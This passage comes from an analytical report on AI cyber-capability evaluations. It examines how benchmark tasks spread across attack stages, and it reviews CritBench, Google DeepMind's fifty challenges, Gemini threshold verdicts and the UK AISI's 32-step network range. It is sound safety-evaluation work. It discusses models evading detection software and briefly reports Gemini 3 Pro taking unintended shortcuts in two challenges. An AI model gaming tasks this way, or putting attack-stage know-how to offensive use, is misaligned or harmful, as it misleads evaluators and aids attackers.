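Evaluators can avoid that by publishing a stage profile, which gives the success rate for each stage. The International Network recommends measuring the components of an ability separately, or at least in a way that does not confuse them. A profile of A would show that it fails at the end of the chain. The profile should give the number of tasks as well as the percentage, because 0 of 2 is much weaker evidence of inability than 0 of 16. The decision-maker still has to choose a rule, though, and someone in a hurry may just average the figures.

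A single number for unevenness is less reliable. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) suggests reporting the 10th percentile of task scores, so that a good average can't hide very poor results. If each task's score equaled the success rate for its stage, the 10th percentile would be 20% for both A and B. It doesn't reflect A's complete failure at actions on objectives because that stage has only 5% of the tasks, so the surplus of reconnaissance tasks distorts this measure too.

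Evaluators can reweight the results after the tests without running new ones. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents in six occupational domains, gives each domain equal weight, whether it has 11 tasks or 23. Weighting attack stages equally in the same way produces the stage mean. Evaluators with a target profile could use its weights instead, but the result then depends on the target. In the Porter comparison, A scores 32.5% and B scores 70.5% under the late-weighted target. Under the reconnaissance-weighted target, they score 59% and 48%, almost the same as their pooled scores.

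Weighting cannot make up for a stage having only two tasks, and giving that stage more weight makes the score more uncertain. One actions-on-objectives task is worth 2.5 points in the pooled score and 10 under the late-weighted target. In the stage mean it is worth 7.1 points, eight times as much as a reconnaissance task. If the evaluators knew only that A had failed both tasks, its true success rate at that stage could be as high as 78%, which would raise its stage mean from 41% to 52.5%. A could therefore be on either side of the pass mark, and the evaluators would need more actions-on-objectives tasks to find out which.

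## Two benchmarks mapped to ATT&CK: why tasks collect on some stages

Adding tasks to a stage that has few can be difficult, because some parts of an attack are much harder than others to turn into a task with a checkable answer. Two benchmarks that use the ATT&CK catalogue show how this makes a suite uneven, though their tasks collect on different stages.

### One hundred requests for help

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's February 2025 paper, which questioned the danger of AI-written phishing emails, also contains a small benchmark. It covers a modest kind of misuse, in which an attacker asks a chatbot for help with one technical job, such as fixing a script. The researchers wrote 100 prompts by hand and worded them neutrally to avoid revealing the attacker's goal. One prompt can count towards several tactics, so the hits below add up to 126.

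| Tactic | Attacker's goal | Prompts | Techniques listed under the tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Study the target from outside | 3 | 44 |
| Resource development | Acquire accounts, servers or tools | 0 | 47 |
| Initial access | Get in | 0 | 96 |
| Execution | Run code on a machine | 9 | 87 |
| Persistence | Keep access | 18 | 283 |
| Privilege escalation | Gain more rights on a machine | 16 | 211 |
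| Defence evasion | Avoid detection | 23 | 457 |
| Credential access | Steal passwords and keys | 16 | 223 |
| Discovery | Look around inside the network | 17 | 167 |
| Lateral movement | Spread to other machines | 0 | 66 |
| Collection | Gather data | 17 | 109 |
| Command and control | Steer the machines from outside | 7 | 140 |

The benchmark has prompts for nine of the twelve tactics, so it meets the range criterion. An equal spread across those nine would be 14 hits each. Only 23 of the 126 hits would have to move to reach that spread, which gives a balance index of 0.82. If the three empty tactics count, the index drops to 0.65.

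Most of this suite's hits concern what an attacker does after breaking in, which is almost the reverse of the 40-task example. Lukošiūtė and Swanda explain that they chose techniques for which they could write a detailed prompt and check the answer automatically. Their program either checks the answer for certain words or runs the model's script in a sealed test environment. Reconnaissance and initial access depend on the exact target, so they are hard to ask about outside a concrete attack.

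They also mention that persistence, defence evasion and privilege escalation often depend on the platform. Platform dependence can't have been much of an obstacle, since those three tactics have 57 of the 126 hits. A task writer can name the operating system or cloud service in the prompt, but can't easily supply a whole organisation to attack.

Reconnaissance has only three prompts, but it has more than defence evasion relative to its number of techniques. The three prompts equal about 7% of the techniques listed under reconnaissance, while the 23 defence-evasion prompts equal about 5% of the techniques listed under defence evasion. If a target profile weighted each tactic by its number of techniques, Porter's index would be 0.82. That profile would be a poor target for a threshold verdict, since a long list of techniques may only mean that defenders have recorded many variants of the same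 thing.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested three models, which complied with 90% to 99% of the prompts. GPT-4 answered 52% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33%. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but even at the time they gave no information about initial access or lateral movement. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that the models' usefulness to real attackers could depend on which parts of an attack the attackers want help with.

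Automatic grading has drawbacks within each tactic too, because matching words works best for questions with short, predictable answers and can reject a valid answer that the graders didn't foresee. The grading appeared reasonably accurate in a manual check of some responses, but that check couldn't cover questions that were left out because they were too open-ended.

### Eighty-one tasks on power substations

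*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tests AI agents on digital substations, the parts of a power grid in which networked devices control switches and protective equipment. The agent reads configuration files in 30 of the 81 tasks, analyses recorded network traffic in another 30, and interacts with a simulated live device in the remaining 21.

The tasks map to four tactics in ATT&CK for industrial control systems: discovery, collection, evasion and impact (disrupting or damaging the physical process). Keppler and colleagues write that discovery and collection dominate the easier tiers of the benchmark, while impact and evasion occupy the harder ones.

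Their mapping lists techniques but not the number of tasks for each, so we can calculate only an upper limit for the balance index. File and traffic tasks map only to discovery and collection, so those two tactics have at least 60 of the 81 tasks. An equal spread over the four tactics would put 40.5 tasks on discovery and collection together. If each task counts for one tactic, at least 19.5 tasks would have to move, even if all 21 live tasks are on evasion or impact, and the index could be at most 0.76.

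For the index to reach 0.7, at least 17 of the live tasks would have to be on evasion or impact. At most 16 can be, because five of the ten live tasks described in the paper's appendix only ask the agent to take an inventory or record information. This keeps the index just below 0.70. If about half of all the live tasks ask only for this kind of work, the index is around 0.63.

CritBench also does badly on range, covering at most 44% of the tactics in the industrial catalogue. Its mapping includes four tactics, and the catalogue has at least five others, which are initial access, execution, persistence, lateral movement and blocking safety responses.

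Keppler and colleagues don't say why they wrote 60 passive tasks and only 21 live ones, but a likely reason is that passive tasks take less work to create. One configuration file can supply many questions. Of the ten file tasks in the appendix, five require the agent to count something, and a program can grade the answer by comparing text. A live task needs a working simulation of the device, plus a separate monitor to check whether the agent changed the device's state.

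### Late stages or hard tasks

The paper reports scores by task type rather than by difficulty tier or tactic. Overall, the five models solved between 43.3% (GPT-5 nano) and 86.4% (GPT-5.1) of the tasks. Keppler and colleagues also compared agents that had only general-purpose commands with agents that had CritLayer, a set of ready-made tools for substation protocols. Each table cell gives the score without CritLayer, then with it. The last row is a simple average of the five models.

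| Model | Configuration files | Recorded traffic | Live device |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7% → 94.7% | 85.0% → 93.3% | 60.1% → 98.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80.5% → 96.9% | 90.0% → 86.7% | 25.5% → 82.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.4% → 97.4% | 75.0% → 86.7% | 31.2% → 82.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3% → 96.1% | 76.7% → 83.3% | 48.3% → 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.7% → 79.1% | 23.3% → 33.3% | 39.9% → 57.2% |
| Average | 77.5% → 92.8% | 70.0% → 76.7% | 41.0% → 79.4% |

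The results without the tools suggest that the models can gather information about a substation but can't do much to it. With the tools, the average on live tasks nearly doubles and exceeds the average on traffic tasks, and GPT-5.1 does better on the live device than on the files. Much of the original gap therefore came from the difficulty of handling unfamiliar protocols with general-purpose commands, not from an inability to carry out the later part of an attack.

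The live tasks include some discovery, so these figures don't measure impact alone. Keppler and colleagues report low accuracy on tasks with severe physical effects, where the models often explored the device successfully but failed to change the right setting.

If the late-stage tasks are also the hard ones, stage and difficulty are confounded, meaning they vary together and the results can't show which one caused a low score. The system may be weak at that stage or at hard tasks of any kind. The traffic tasks give some support to the second explanation. The harder ones require an agent to link devices across several recordings, and the smaller models often lost track even though they were still only gathering information.

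Having the same number of tasks at each stage doesn't make scores comparable across stages if the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a suite has 20 discovery tasks, 18 easy and 2 hard, and 20 impact tasks, 2 easy and 18 hard. A system that solves 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, whatever the stage, would average 84% on discovery and 36% on impact, even though the balance index is a perfect 1. Evaluators could compare tasks of equal difficulty, but they would have only two easy impact tasks and two hard discovery tasks. With ten easy and ten hard tasks at each stage, the system would average 60% on both.

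For a threshold about autonomous attacks, tasks at each stage should be as hard as that stage usually is. If late stages really are harder, removing the difference in difficulty would remove a fact about attacks, and if a system can't manage the last stage under realistic conditions, the reason hardly matters. But the difficulty has to come from the attack rather than from the test. An evaluator who tested Qwen3.5 without special tools would have recorded 25.5% on live tasks, while an attacker with suitable tools could have got something closer to 82.4%. For a threshold about helping human attackers, the 25.5% figure would be badly misleading.

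Testing a late stage in isolation can also make it too easy. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of AI systems for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), discusses benchmarks that test stages separately, such as PentestEval, which has 346 tasks in 12 scenarios. Separate tests help to locate a weak stage, but they start from idealised situations, and the paper concludes that they can't show whether a system could plan and complete a whole attack.

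### What Webb's depth criterion would catch

Applying Webb's depth-of-knowledge criterion to each stage separately would reveal early-stage tasks that are too simple. Counting devices in a configuration file is probably less demanding than working out which device an attacker would need to control. CritBench also maps auditing configuration files to the technique Project File Infection, although spotting an unauthorised change is quite different from making one. Reviewers would have good reason to rate such tasks as less demanding than the techniques they are supposed to represent.

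However, the criterion sets no upper limit on difficulty. Tasks far harder than the threshold requires would all meet it, yet a system capable enough to reach the threshold could fail every one of them. A suite with easy discovery tasks and extremely hard impact tasks might therefore fail the depth criterion for discovery and meet it for impact, when both sets of tasks need correcting.

Depth also differs from difficulty. Webb's levels describe the kind of thinking a question requires, so recalling an obscure fact is a low-level task even if few pupils can do it. Much of the models' trouble without CritLayer may have been this kind of low-level difficulty, since its tools gave them structured results and reduced their need to guess commands. Evaluators would have to record difficulty separately, for example by timing skilled people on each task with the tools that attackers normally have.

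### A study that set out to span the tactics

Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) chose the tasks in *From Capabilities to Performance* for coverage from the start. They divided the work on 14 practice machines with known weaknesses into 204 subtasks and sorted these into seven categories linked to ATT&CK. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and three agents with more elaborate designs built on GPT-4. The averages below are simple means across all six.

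| Category | GPT-4 | Average of six agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 100% | 90% |
| Credential attacks | 57% | 51% |
| Exploitation of known vulnerabilities | 70% | 47% |
| Post-exploitation | 82% | 59% |
| Interception of traffic | 0% | 0% |
| Web exploitation | 100% | 83% |
| Attacks on Active Directory (Windows user accounts) | 100% | 92% |

Average success is higher in post-exploitation, which includes gaining more privileges and spreading to other machines, than in exploitation, so success doesn't simply fall as the attack goes on. Every agent failed at interception. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the need to react to network traffic in real time, which has little to do with how late the task comes in the attack.

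Success also meant something different in each category. For reconnaissance, an agent had to identify the openings that lead to a break-in, while for exploitation it had to turn a vulnerability into a serious compromise. Some of the gap between 90% and 47% may come from this difference.

A benchmark can cover every category and still provide little evidence about some of them. Huang and colleagues don't give the number of subtasks per category, but their summary lists only one technique for interception, one for Active Directory, and several for most of the others. GPT-4's overall score of 72.7% is the unweighted average of its seven category scores, so its zero on interception counts as much as its whole reconnaissance score. Without interception, the average would be 85%.

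### Coverage in other benchmarks

Defenders' data has a different imbalance. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026) reviews the recorded attacks that researchers use to train and test intrusion detectors for industrial systems. One study it cites mapped 97 attack types from 32 public datasets to the attack chain and found later stages much better represented than earlier ones. Another found that most of the coverage was of impact and of blocking safety responses, with very little of initial access or lateral movement. A plausible explanation is that a disrupted process shows up clearly in sensor readings, while a quiet intrusion is harder to stage and label. If so, these examples also collect at the stages where they are easiest to produce, which here are at the end of the attack.

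No one seems to have published a 2026 audit that counts tasks by stage across cyber benchmarks. The closest is a position paper by Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They argue that eleven widely used benchmarks leave out critical steps such as command and control and exploit chaining (combining several weaknesses in one attack). But they group the benchmarks by skill, such as detecting or patching vulnerabilities, and don't give the number of tasks per stage. Their claim also covers only those eleven, and another benchmark, by Lukošiūtė and Swanda, has seven prompts on command and control.

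Zhuo and colleagues add that exploit chaining is much harder than reconnaissance, and they give writing and sending phishing emails as an example of reconnaissance. In the seven-stage chain, sending such an email would be delivery. An audit would need to define the stages first and record how hard the tasks are, or it would repeat the confounding in CritBench on a larger scale.

Some developers acknowledge gaps in their own tests. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report says that poor results on its capture-the-flag exercises don't rule out that the model could help human attackers work faster on phases the exercises don't cover. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, lists the coordination of long attack chains among the areas its tests under-represent. It still rates the model's cyber risk as "moderate", partly because the model did no better than other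 open models on the same tests. That comparison helps show whether the model adds to the existing risk, but it can't fill the gap, because the other models took the same incomplete tests.

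## Google DeepMind's fifty challenges

Google DeepMind tried to avoid such gaps by deciding which parts of an attack mattered before writing any tasks. In March 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues published a framework with 50 new challenges, based on records of real attacks and an analysis of what slows attackers down.

### From misuse records to bottlenecks

The researchers began with a catalogue by Google's Threat Intelligence Group of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They also used a public database of major incidents, reports by security companies and advice from outside experts. They then chose types of attack that are common, do serious harm and seem likely to become easier with AI. They count seven types but describe six: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a service until it stops working), interception of communications, SQL injection (tricking a website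 into running the attacker's database commands) and zero-day attacks, which exploit weaknesses that nobody has reported yet.

Rodriguez and colleagues compare this selection to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. Just as a price index tracks what the same goods cost from year to year, their framework tracks what the same attacks would cost as AI improves. That cost includes time, labour, expert knowledge and the difficulty of repeating an attack against many targets.

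The researchers look for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers struggle most and defenders have a better chance of stopping them. They consider the resources a human attacker normally needs for each stage of each attack, then judge how much AI could reduce them. For example, finding an unknown weakness in software can take specialists months, so a system that automated much of the search would save attackers a lot of time. By this reasoning, a system that excels at a stage requiring few resources matters much less. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly advises companies to map out misuse scenarios and identify the stages where an attacker would need AI or benefit greatly from it.

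This is a better way to choose tasks than writing whatever is easiest to grade, because it gives evaluators a reason to have more tasks at some stages than at others. But it relies heavily on the records and on expert judgement. The misuse records come from the Gemini activity of known hacking groups, so they could miss attackers who use other models or whom Google hasn't identified. Sorting the records into stages is also difficult. The paper's table of examples lists studying how a target's detection software works both under reconnaissance and under delivery and exploitation.

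The framework's last step combines the results into a "cost differential score", which may give more weight to common attacks or critical stages. Such weights, if published, would be a target profile. However, Rodriguez and colleagues report the share of challenges solved by the model they tested and a heat map of where AI might reduce costs.

### What Gemini 2.0 Flash solved

Outside organisations helped write the challenges, which come in three formats. Some require the model to find and exploit a weakness in a single machine or program. Others require it to do a job without triggering detection software, and the rest take place in a simulated network of several machines. In every challenge, the model looks for a hidden piece of text called a flag. It could run up to 30 commands per attempt, and an attempt succeeded if the flag appeared anywhere in a command, its result or the model's answer.

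The researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now several generations old. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges:

| Difficulty | Solved |
|---|---|
| Strawman (checks that the model can follow simple orders) | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | 1 of 12 |

One version of the paper's text gives a total of 12 solved challenges, six of them easy and none hard. But the same version lists four easy, four medium and one hard challenge among the model's successes, and elsewhere it says the model solved half of the easy ones. Both details support a total of 11.

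Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could neither carry out an attack from start to finish nor significantly assist with a high-impact one. It often made small mistakes in commands, which added up in long tasks. It also tended to fall back on generic strategies or keep trying slight variations of the same strategy.

### How evenly the fifty challenges are spread

The paper also groups the challenges into clusters by the skill they test and gives the share solved in each. The probable size of each cluster can be worked out from these percentages, so the last two columns of the table are inferences, not published figures.

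| Skill | Share solved | Inferred challenges | Inferred number solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection) | 40% | 15 | 6 |
| Malware development | 30% | 10 | 3 |
| Information gathering | 11.11% | 9 | 1 |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 16 | 1 |

A share of 6.25% is one in 16, so the number of challenges in the last cluster must be a multiple of 16. By the same reasoning, the number is a multiple of nine for information gathering, ten for malware development and five for operational security. If each challenge belongs to exactly one cluster, only two combinations add up to 50. One is in the table. The other has five challenges on operational security and 20 on malware development, but then the model would have solved 10 challenges in total instead of 11. The list of successes also includes six challenges on avoiding detection, which is consistent with six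 out of 15 but not with two out of five.

The assumption that each challenge belongs to only one cluster could be wrong, because Rodriguez and colleagues write that each challenge tests "at least one" bottleneck skill. Some challenges might therefore be counted twice. But the cluster sizes add up to exactly 50 and the successes to exactly 11, which would be unlikely with double counting.

An equal spread would put 12.5 challenges in each cluster. Operational security has 2.5 more than that and vulnerability exploitation has 3.5 more, so six of the 50 would have to move, and the balance index is 0.88. The pooled score is 22%, and the unweighted mean of the four cluster scores is 21.8%. At an index of 0.88 the two could differ by as much as 12 points, but they hardly differ here because the model did well in one of the large clusters and badly in the other.

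An index of 0.88 is well above the 0.7 cutoff, but sorting 50 tasks into four clusters at random would give an average of about 0.90, so the score isn't evidence of careful planning. Rodriguez and colleagues chose the challenges for their relevance to bottlenecks and weren't aiming for equal shares.

The four clusters are not the seven attack stages either. For those, the paper has a table of 32 representative challenges, named by technique:

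| Stage | Representative challenges |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 5 |
| Weaponization | 4 |
| Delivery | 4 |
| Exploitation | 8 |
| Installation | 3 |
| Command and control | 4 |
| Actions on objectives | 4 |

The index for these 32 is also 0.88, but it is based on techniques rather than the whole suite. The paper describes the remaining 18 challenges as variants of the 32 but doesn't place them in the table, so outsiders can't classify them. If all 18 were variants of exploitation challenges, the index for the full 50 would be 0.62. If they filled the gaps at the other stages, it could be as high as 0.98. The full suite might therefore pass or fail the usual cutoff.

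### The high score for avoiding detection

The 40% score for operational security is the most surprising result, since hiding from detection software sounds harder than most of what the other clusters require. One reason, according to Rodriguez and colleagues, is that these challenges usually don't need a long series of perfectly written commands. The cluster's score may therefore depend partly on the form of its tasks, just as stage and difficulty were confounded in CritBench.

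The scoring rule probably matters even more. The model made about 25 attempts per challenge on average, and a single success was enough to count the challenge as solved. The paper gives the model's success rate for each of the six evasion challenges it solved:

| Challenge on avoiding detection | Difficulty | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Search files, with the detection method known | Easy | 50% |
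| Encrypt files, with the detection method known | Easy | 44% |
| Search files, with the detection method unknown | Medium | 5% |
| Encrypt files, with the detection method unknown | Medium | 10% |
| Search files against a commonly used security product, method known | Medium | 10% |
| Search files against the same product, method unknown | Hard | 10% |

The average success rate across the 15 challenges in the inferred operational security cluster is 8.6%, counting the nine unsolved challenges as zeros. The same calculation for vulnerability exploitation gives between 3% and 4%, depending on which of two solved challenges belongs in that category. The operational security rate is still higher, but by a factor of two or three instead of more than six.

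The success rate per attempt is the better measure for the challenges on avoiding detection, because a failed attempt may alert the defender and end the attack. Counting a challenge as solved after one success makes more sense when an attacker can retry freely. The per-attempt rate also makes it easier to reconcile two of the paper's conclusions. Rodriguez and colleagues call the model "moderately effective" at helping attackers stay undetected, yet incapable of significantly assisting with high-impact attacks. The model was moderately effective when it knew how the detection worked, and rarely succeeded otherwise.

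The six challenges are also closely related, since all of them involve searching or encrypting a file system, so they provide less evidence than six unrelated successes would. Even if the challenges were independent, the 95% interval for six successes out of 15 would run from 16% to 68%.

The 30% for malware development may be weaker still. The 11 successes are the six evasion challenges, the two strawman challenges, a network reconnaissance challenge and two challenges on exploiting weaknesses. If the reconnaissance challenge belongs to information gathering and one of the exploitation challenges to vulnerability exploitation, the three successes in malware development must be the other exploitation challenge and the two strawman ones. Most of the successes in this cluster would then show only that the model can follow simple orders. Reviewers who applied Webb's depth-of-knowledge criterion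 would probably rate both strawman challenges as too easy.

### Whether exploitation gets too much attention

The 40-task example has a surplus of reconnaissance tasks, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues see a surplus in exploitation and gaps in reconnaissance, evasion and persistence. However, they accept that earlier work did "not strictly" overlook reconnaissance inside a network.

Google DeepMind's researchers support their view of exploitation by discussing the kinds of tests in use, without counting the tasks at each stage in other suites. Capture-the-flag puzzles typically involve breaking into a single machine, which fits their complaint. The benchmark by Lukošiūtė and Swanda is a counterexample, since it has more prompts on defence evasion than on any other tactic. But those prompts ask for help with a script or command, while Google DeepMind's challenges require a system to get past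 working detection software, so evasion may well have been neglected in tests of what AI agents can do.

Google DeepMind's own suite doesn't reduce the emphasis on exploitation much. Vulnerability exploitation is the largest of the inferred clusters, and exploitation has twice as many representative challenges as most other stages. Google DeepMind also added a cluster on avoiding detection that is nearly as large. This seems reasonable if both skills are real bottlenecks, and it shows that a team can correct a gap without cutting the tasks that other teams write.

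Information gathering is the smallest cluster, with nine challenges. A system that solved only those nine would have a pooled score of 18%, while a system that could do only reconnaissance would score 40% on the 40-task suite. A pass mark on Google DeepMind's suite would therefore be less likely to produce the false alarm described earlier, though a system whose main strength was finding targets could still score below the mark.

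### From single skills to simulated attacks

Google uses the 50 challenges, which it calls its "key skills" benchmark, to help decide whether its models have reached a capability threshold, or "critical capability level". For each level, Google also sets a lower alert threshold so that it knows when a model might reach the critical level before the next assessment.

Google used to test for two cyber thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). One covered autonomous attacks, and Google tested for it mainly with other capture-the-flag exercises, from undergraduate to professional level. The other, Cyber Uplift Level 1, covers help for human attackers, and Google tested for it with the key skills benchmark. Google judged that its model had reached neither threshold, although the model had crossed the alert threshold for uplift.

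By November 2025, when Google published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, it had retired the other exercises because they added little to the key skills results. The report gives a cyber verdict only for Cyber Uplift Level 1 and concentrates on the 12 hard challenges, which leaves out 38 of the 50.

| Model | Hard challenges solved | Google's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 of 12 | Unable to assist significantly with high-impact attacks |
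| Gemini 2.5 | 6 of 12 | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 of 12 | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached |

Dropping the easier challenges makes sense once a model solves nearly all of them, but the index of 0.88 doesn't apply to the hard ones alone. Twelve challenges on four skills could have an index as low as 0.50. If only one hard challenge tested a particular skill, it might have been the one that Gemini 3 Pro failed.

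Google had also redefined the four skills as reconnaissance, tool development, tool usage and operational security. Vulnerability exploitation, the largest cluster in the 2025 paper, was no longer a separate category. The same 50 challenges could therefore have a different balance index, as in the 40-task example.

The increase from one to 11 also reflects changes in the tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash could only run shell commands, whereas Gemini 3 Pro could also run Python scripts and search the web. Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts has a 10% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 200. More attempts can therefore raise the number solved even if the model is no more capable, though this probably explains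 only part of so large an increase.

Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11 challenges it solved. Experts read the records of those attempts, decided that the model could probably have solved both challenges as intended, and kept them in the total. Counting them was the cautious choice for a safety test, since leaving them out would have made the model look less dangerous.

Google expected the original challenges to become too easy, so it had developed a second set with the same outside partner. Each of these 13 challenges simulates a whole attack, with several stages that the system has to complete in order. A challenge might begin with reconnaissance, followed by a break-in, a survey of the internal network and another break-in. Together, the 13 challenges cover all seven attack types in the 2025 framework. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the challenges, and Google took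 this preliminary result as confirmation that the model was below the critical level.

The score of 0 out of 13 would be strong evidence for a threshold about autonomous attacks, but it is weaker evidence for Cyber Uplift Level 1. A person could take over where the system gets stuck, and the score doesn't show where that was. Google expects even partial automation of the key skills to make attacks cheaper, and the model had just solved 11 of 12 hard challenges on those skills.

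Google has a reasonable defence. To reach the critical level, a model must help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm "at severe scale", which is far more than being useful to an attacker. A model that can solve isolated tasks but can't combine them might save attackers little in a real operation. Google also had experts estimate the costs at each stage of more than ten major attacks from the past 15 years, and how much of each stage AI could automate. The estimates are rough, because one or two experts worked on each attack, but they connect the test results to the threshold. Outside testers had a similar impression of the model, finding it faster than people at some well-defined tasks and weaker on hard ones.

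The result would be more convincing if it included the stage the model reached in each simulated attack. Thirteen challenges are few even for measuring complete attacks. If they were a random sample of realistic attacks and each gave a clear yes or no, 13 failures would be compatible with a model that could complete up to 21% of such attacks.

The threshold had also changed. Google issued the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, between the verdicts on Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and began to focus more on expected real-world harm than on capability alone. Such a change can affect a verdict by itself. For biological and other weapons of mass destruction, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold under the old version, while Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach it under the new one, although it did better on a test of laboratory biology. The two cyber verdicts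 look the same but were based on somewhat different criteria.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Gemini 3.1 Pro was also above the alert threshold and below the critical level, according to the summary of its model card in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

Google's position changed with Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. In the summary of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google states that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" Cyber Uplift Level 1 (quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*). "Unmitigated" means without the safeguards Google adds before release.

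This wording is vague. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google had a formal category for models that might already have reached a critical level, "cannot rule out being at the CCL". A model can approach a level without reaching it, and the alert threshold already flags models that are getting close. Google may have meant the same thing by both phrases. If it didn't, the summary doesn't make clear whether Argon's verdict is a new category or a more serious version of the old alert. thezvi welcomes the report's 217-page length but complains that he often couldn't tell what its scores meant.

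Some of the other cyber results Google announced cover only part of the attack chain. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) describes a test by the security company Wiz, in which models probed live web systems without seeing the source code. Argon did better than Google's specialised 3.8 Flash Cyber model at mapping the systems, finding weaknesses and producing evidence that the weaknesses were real. These steps happen before or during a break-in. The test is useful for assessing the search for unknown weaknesses, which Rodriguez and colleagues identified as a bottleneck, but a good result is little evidence that a model can keep access or avoid detection afterwards.

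Google released Argon in phases. It planned to give selected cyber defenders and its own teams a version without cyber guardrails first, while it strengthened its safeguards against misuse for everyone else.

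## The UK AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, records how far a model gets in a simulated attack as well as whether it finishes. Google reported only whether Gemini 3 Pro finished each of its 13 simulated attacks. AISI's best-known simulation, "The Last Ones", is an attack on a company network in 32 linked steps, from reconnaissance to full control. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The network has about 20 machines on four subnets, or separate sections, according to a joint assessment with AISI's American counterpart, CAISI (2026).

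AISI began with capture-the-flag exercises and later moved to simulated networks. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why. The exercises usually run on a few Linux machines that can all reach each other, contain hardly any false leads, and are graded only on whether the system found the flag. In a larger network, a document on one machine might describe the layout of other parts of the network. The attacker has to explore, remember what it found and sometimes go back.

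### Linked steps and separate tasks

In "The Last Ones", a system reaches later steps only by completing earlier ones, so a system that can't get past step 12 never attempts the last 20. In a suite of separate tasks, a system that fails one task can still attempt all the others.

Small weaknesses therefore add up. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of completing any step it reaches and can't retry. On 32 separate tasks of the same difficulty, it would average 95%. On the linked version, it would finish only 19% of the time and complete about 15 steps on average. (This is illustrative arithmetic. Real models can often retry a step.)

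The two formats can also rank real models differently. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models did about equally well on 70 separate tasks, at all four levels of difficulty. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, while Opus 4.6 reached step 16 on average.

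Irregular, an AI security company, reports a similar pattern on *CyScenarioBench*, its benchmark of connected attack scenarios. Models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of separate tasks underestimate the risk. For autonomous attacks, such tests seem more likely to overestimate it, because they hide these failures and make a model look more capable than it is.

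### Results from April to August 2026

AISI gave each model access to the network at the start and generally ran it ten times. Each run had a limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Model | Results published | Average steps completed | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 (50%) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 (69%) | 3 of 10 |
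| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | – | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | July | 11 (34%) | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | July, updated in August | 17 (53%) | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models | July, updated in August | 28.5 (89%) | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

A dash means AISI plotted the average on a chart without stating the number. The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during its development.

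Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. By August, according to CAISI, four publicly released closed models had finished it, and so had Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer had planned to let anyone download it.

### Average steps and completed attacks

The two measures can support different verdicts, as the results for Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6 show. Their averages are only one step apart, but Kimi K3 finished the attack once and Opus 4.6 never did. Both would meet a threshold of completing half the steps on average, but neither would meet one of finishing the attack in half its runs. If the threshold were at least one completed run, only Kimi K3 would meet it.

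Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps over ten runs combines three runs that completed all 32 steps with seven that averaged about 18. Those seven got only slightly further than a typical run by Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview completed 60 more steps than Opus 4.6 in total, and 48 of them came from the three completed runs.

Completions are the better measure for a threshold about autonomous attacks, because an attacker who controls half a network may have achieved nothing. Even a 30% completion rate is serious if attackers can retry, since five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success.

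The average is more useful for following progress before any model finishes. Without it, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 would both have scored zero, although one got considerably further than the other. But it gives every step the same weight, whether the step takes an expert five minutes or three hours. If the designers had divided the early part of the attack into more steps, the averages would have been different for the same models, much as splitting reconnaissance changed the balance index.

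Neither measure alone shows which skill a model lacks. AISI points out that a model could stall because it can't manage a particular step or because it can't keep planning over a long attack. It might also have run out of tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress near its token limit, so some of its failed runs might have got further with more tokens.

### How evenly the steps cover the attack

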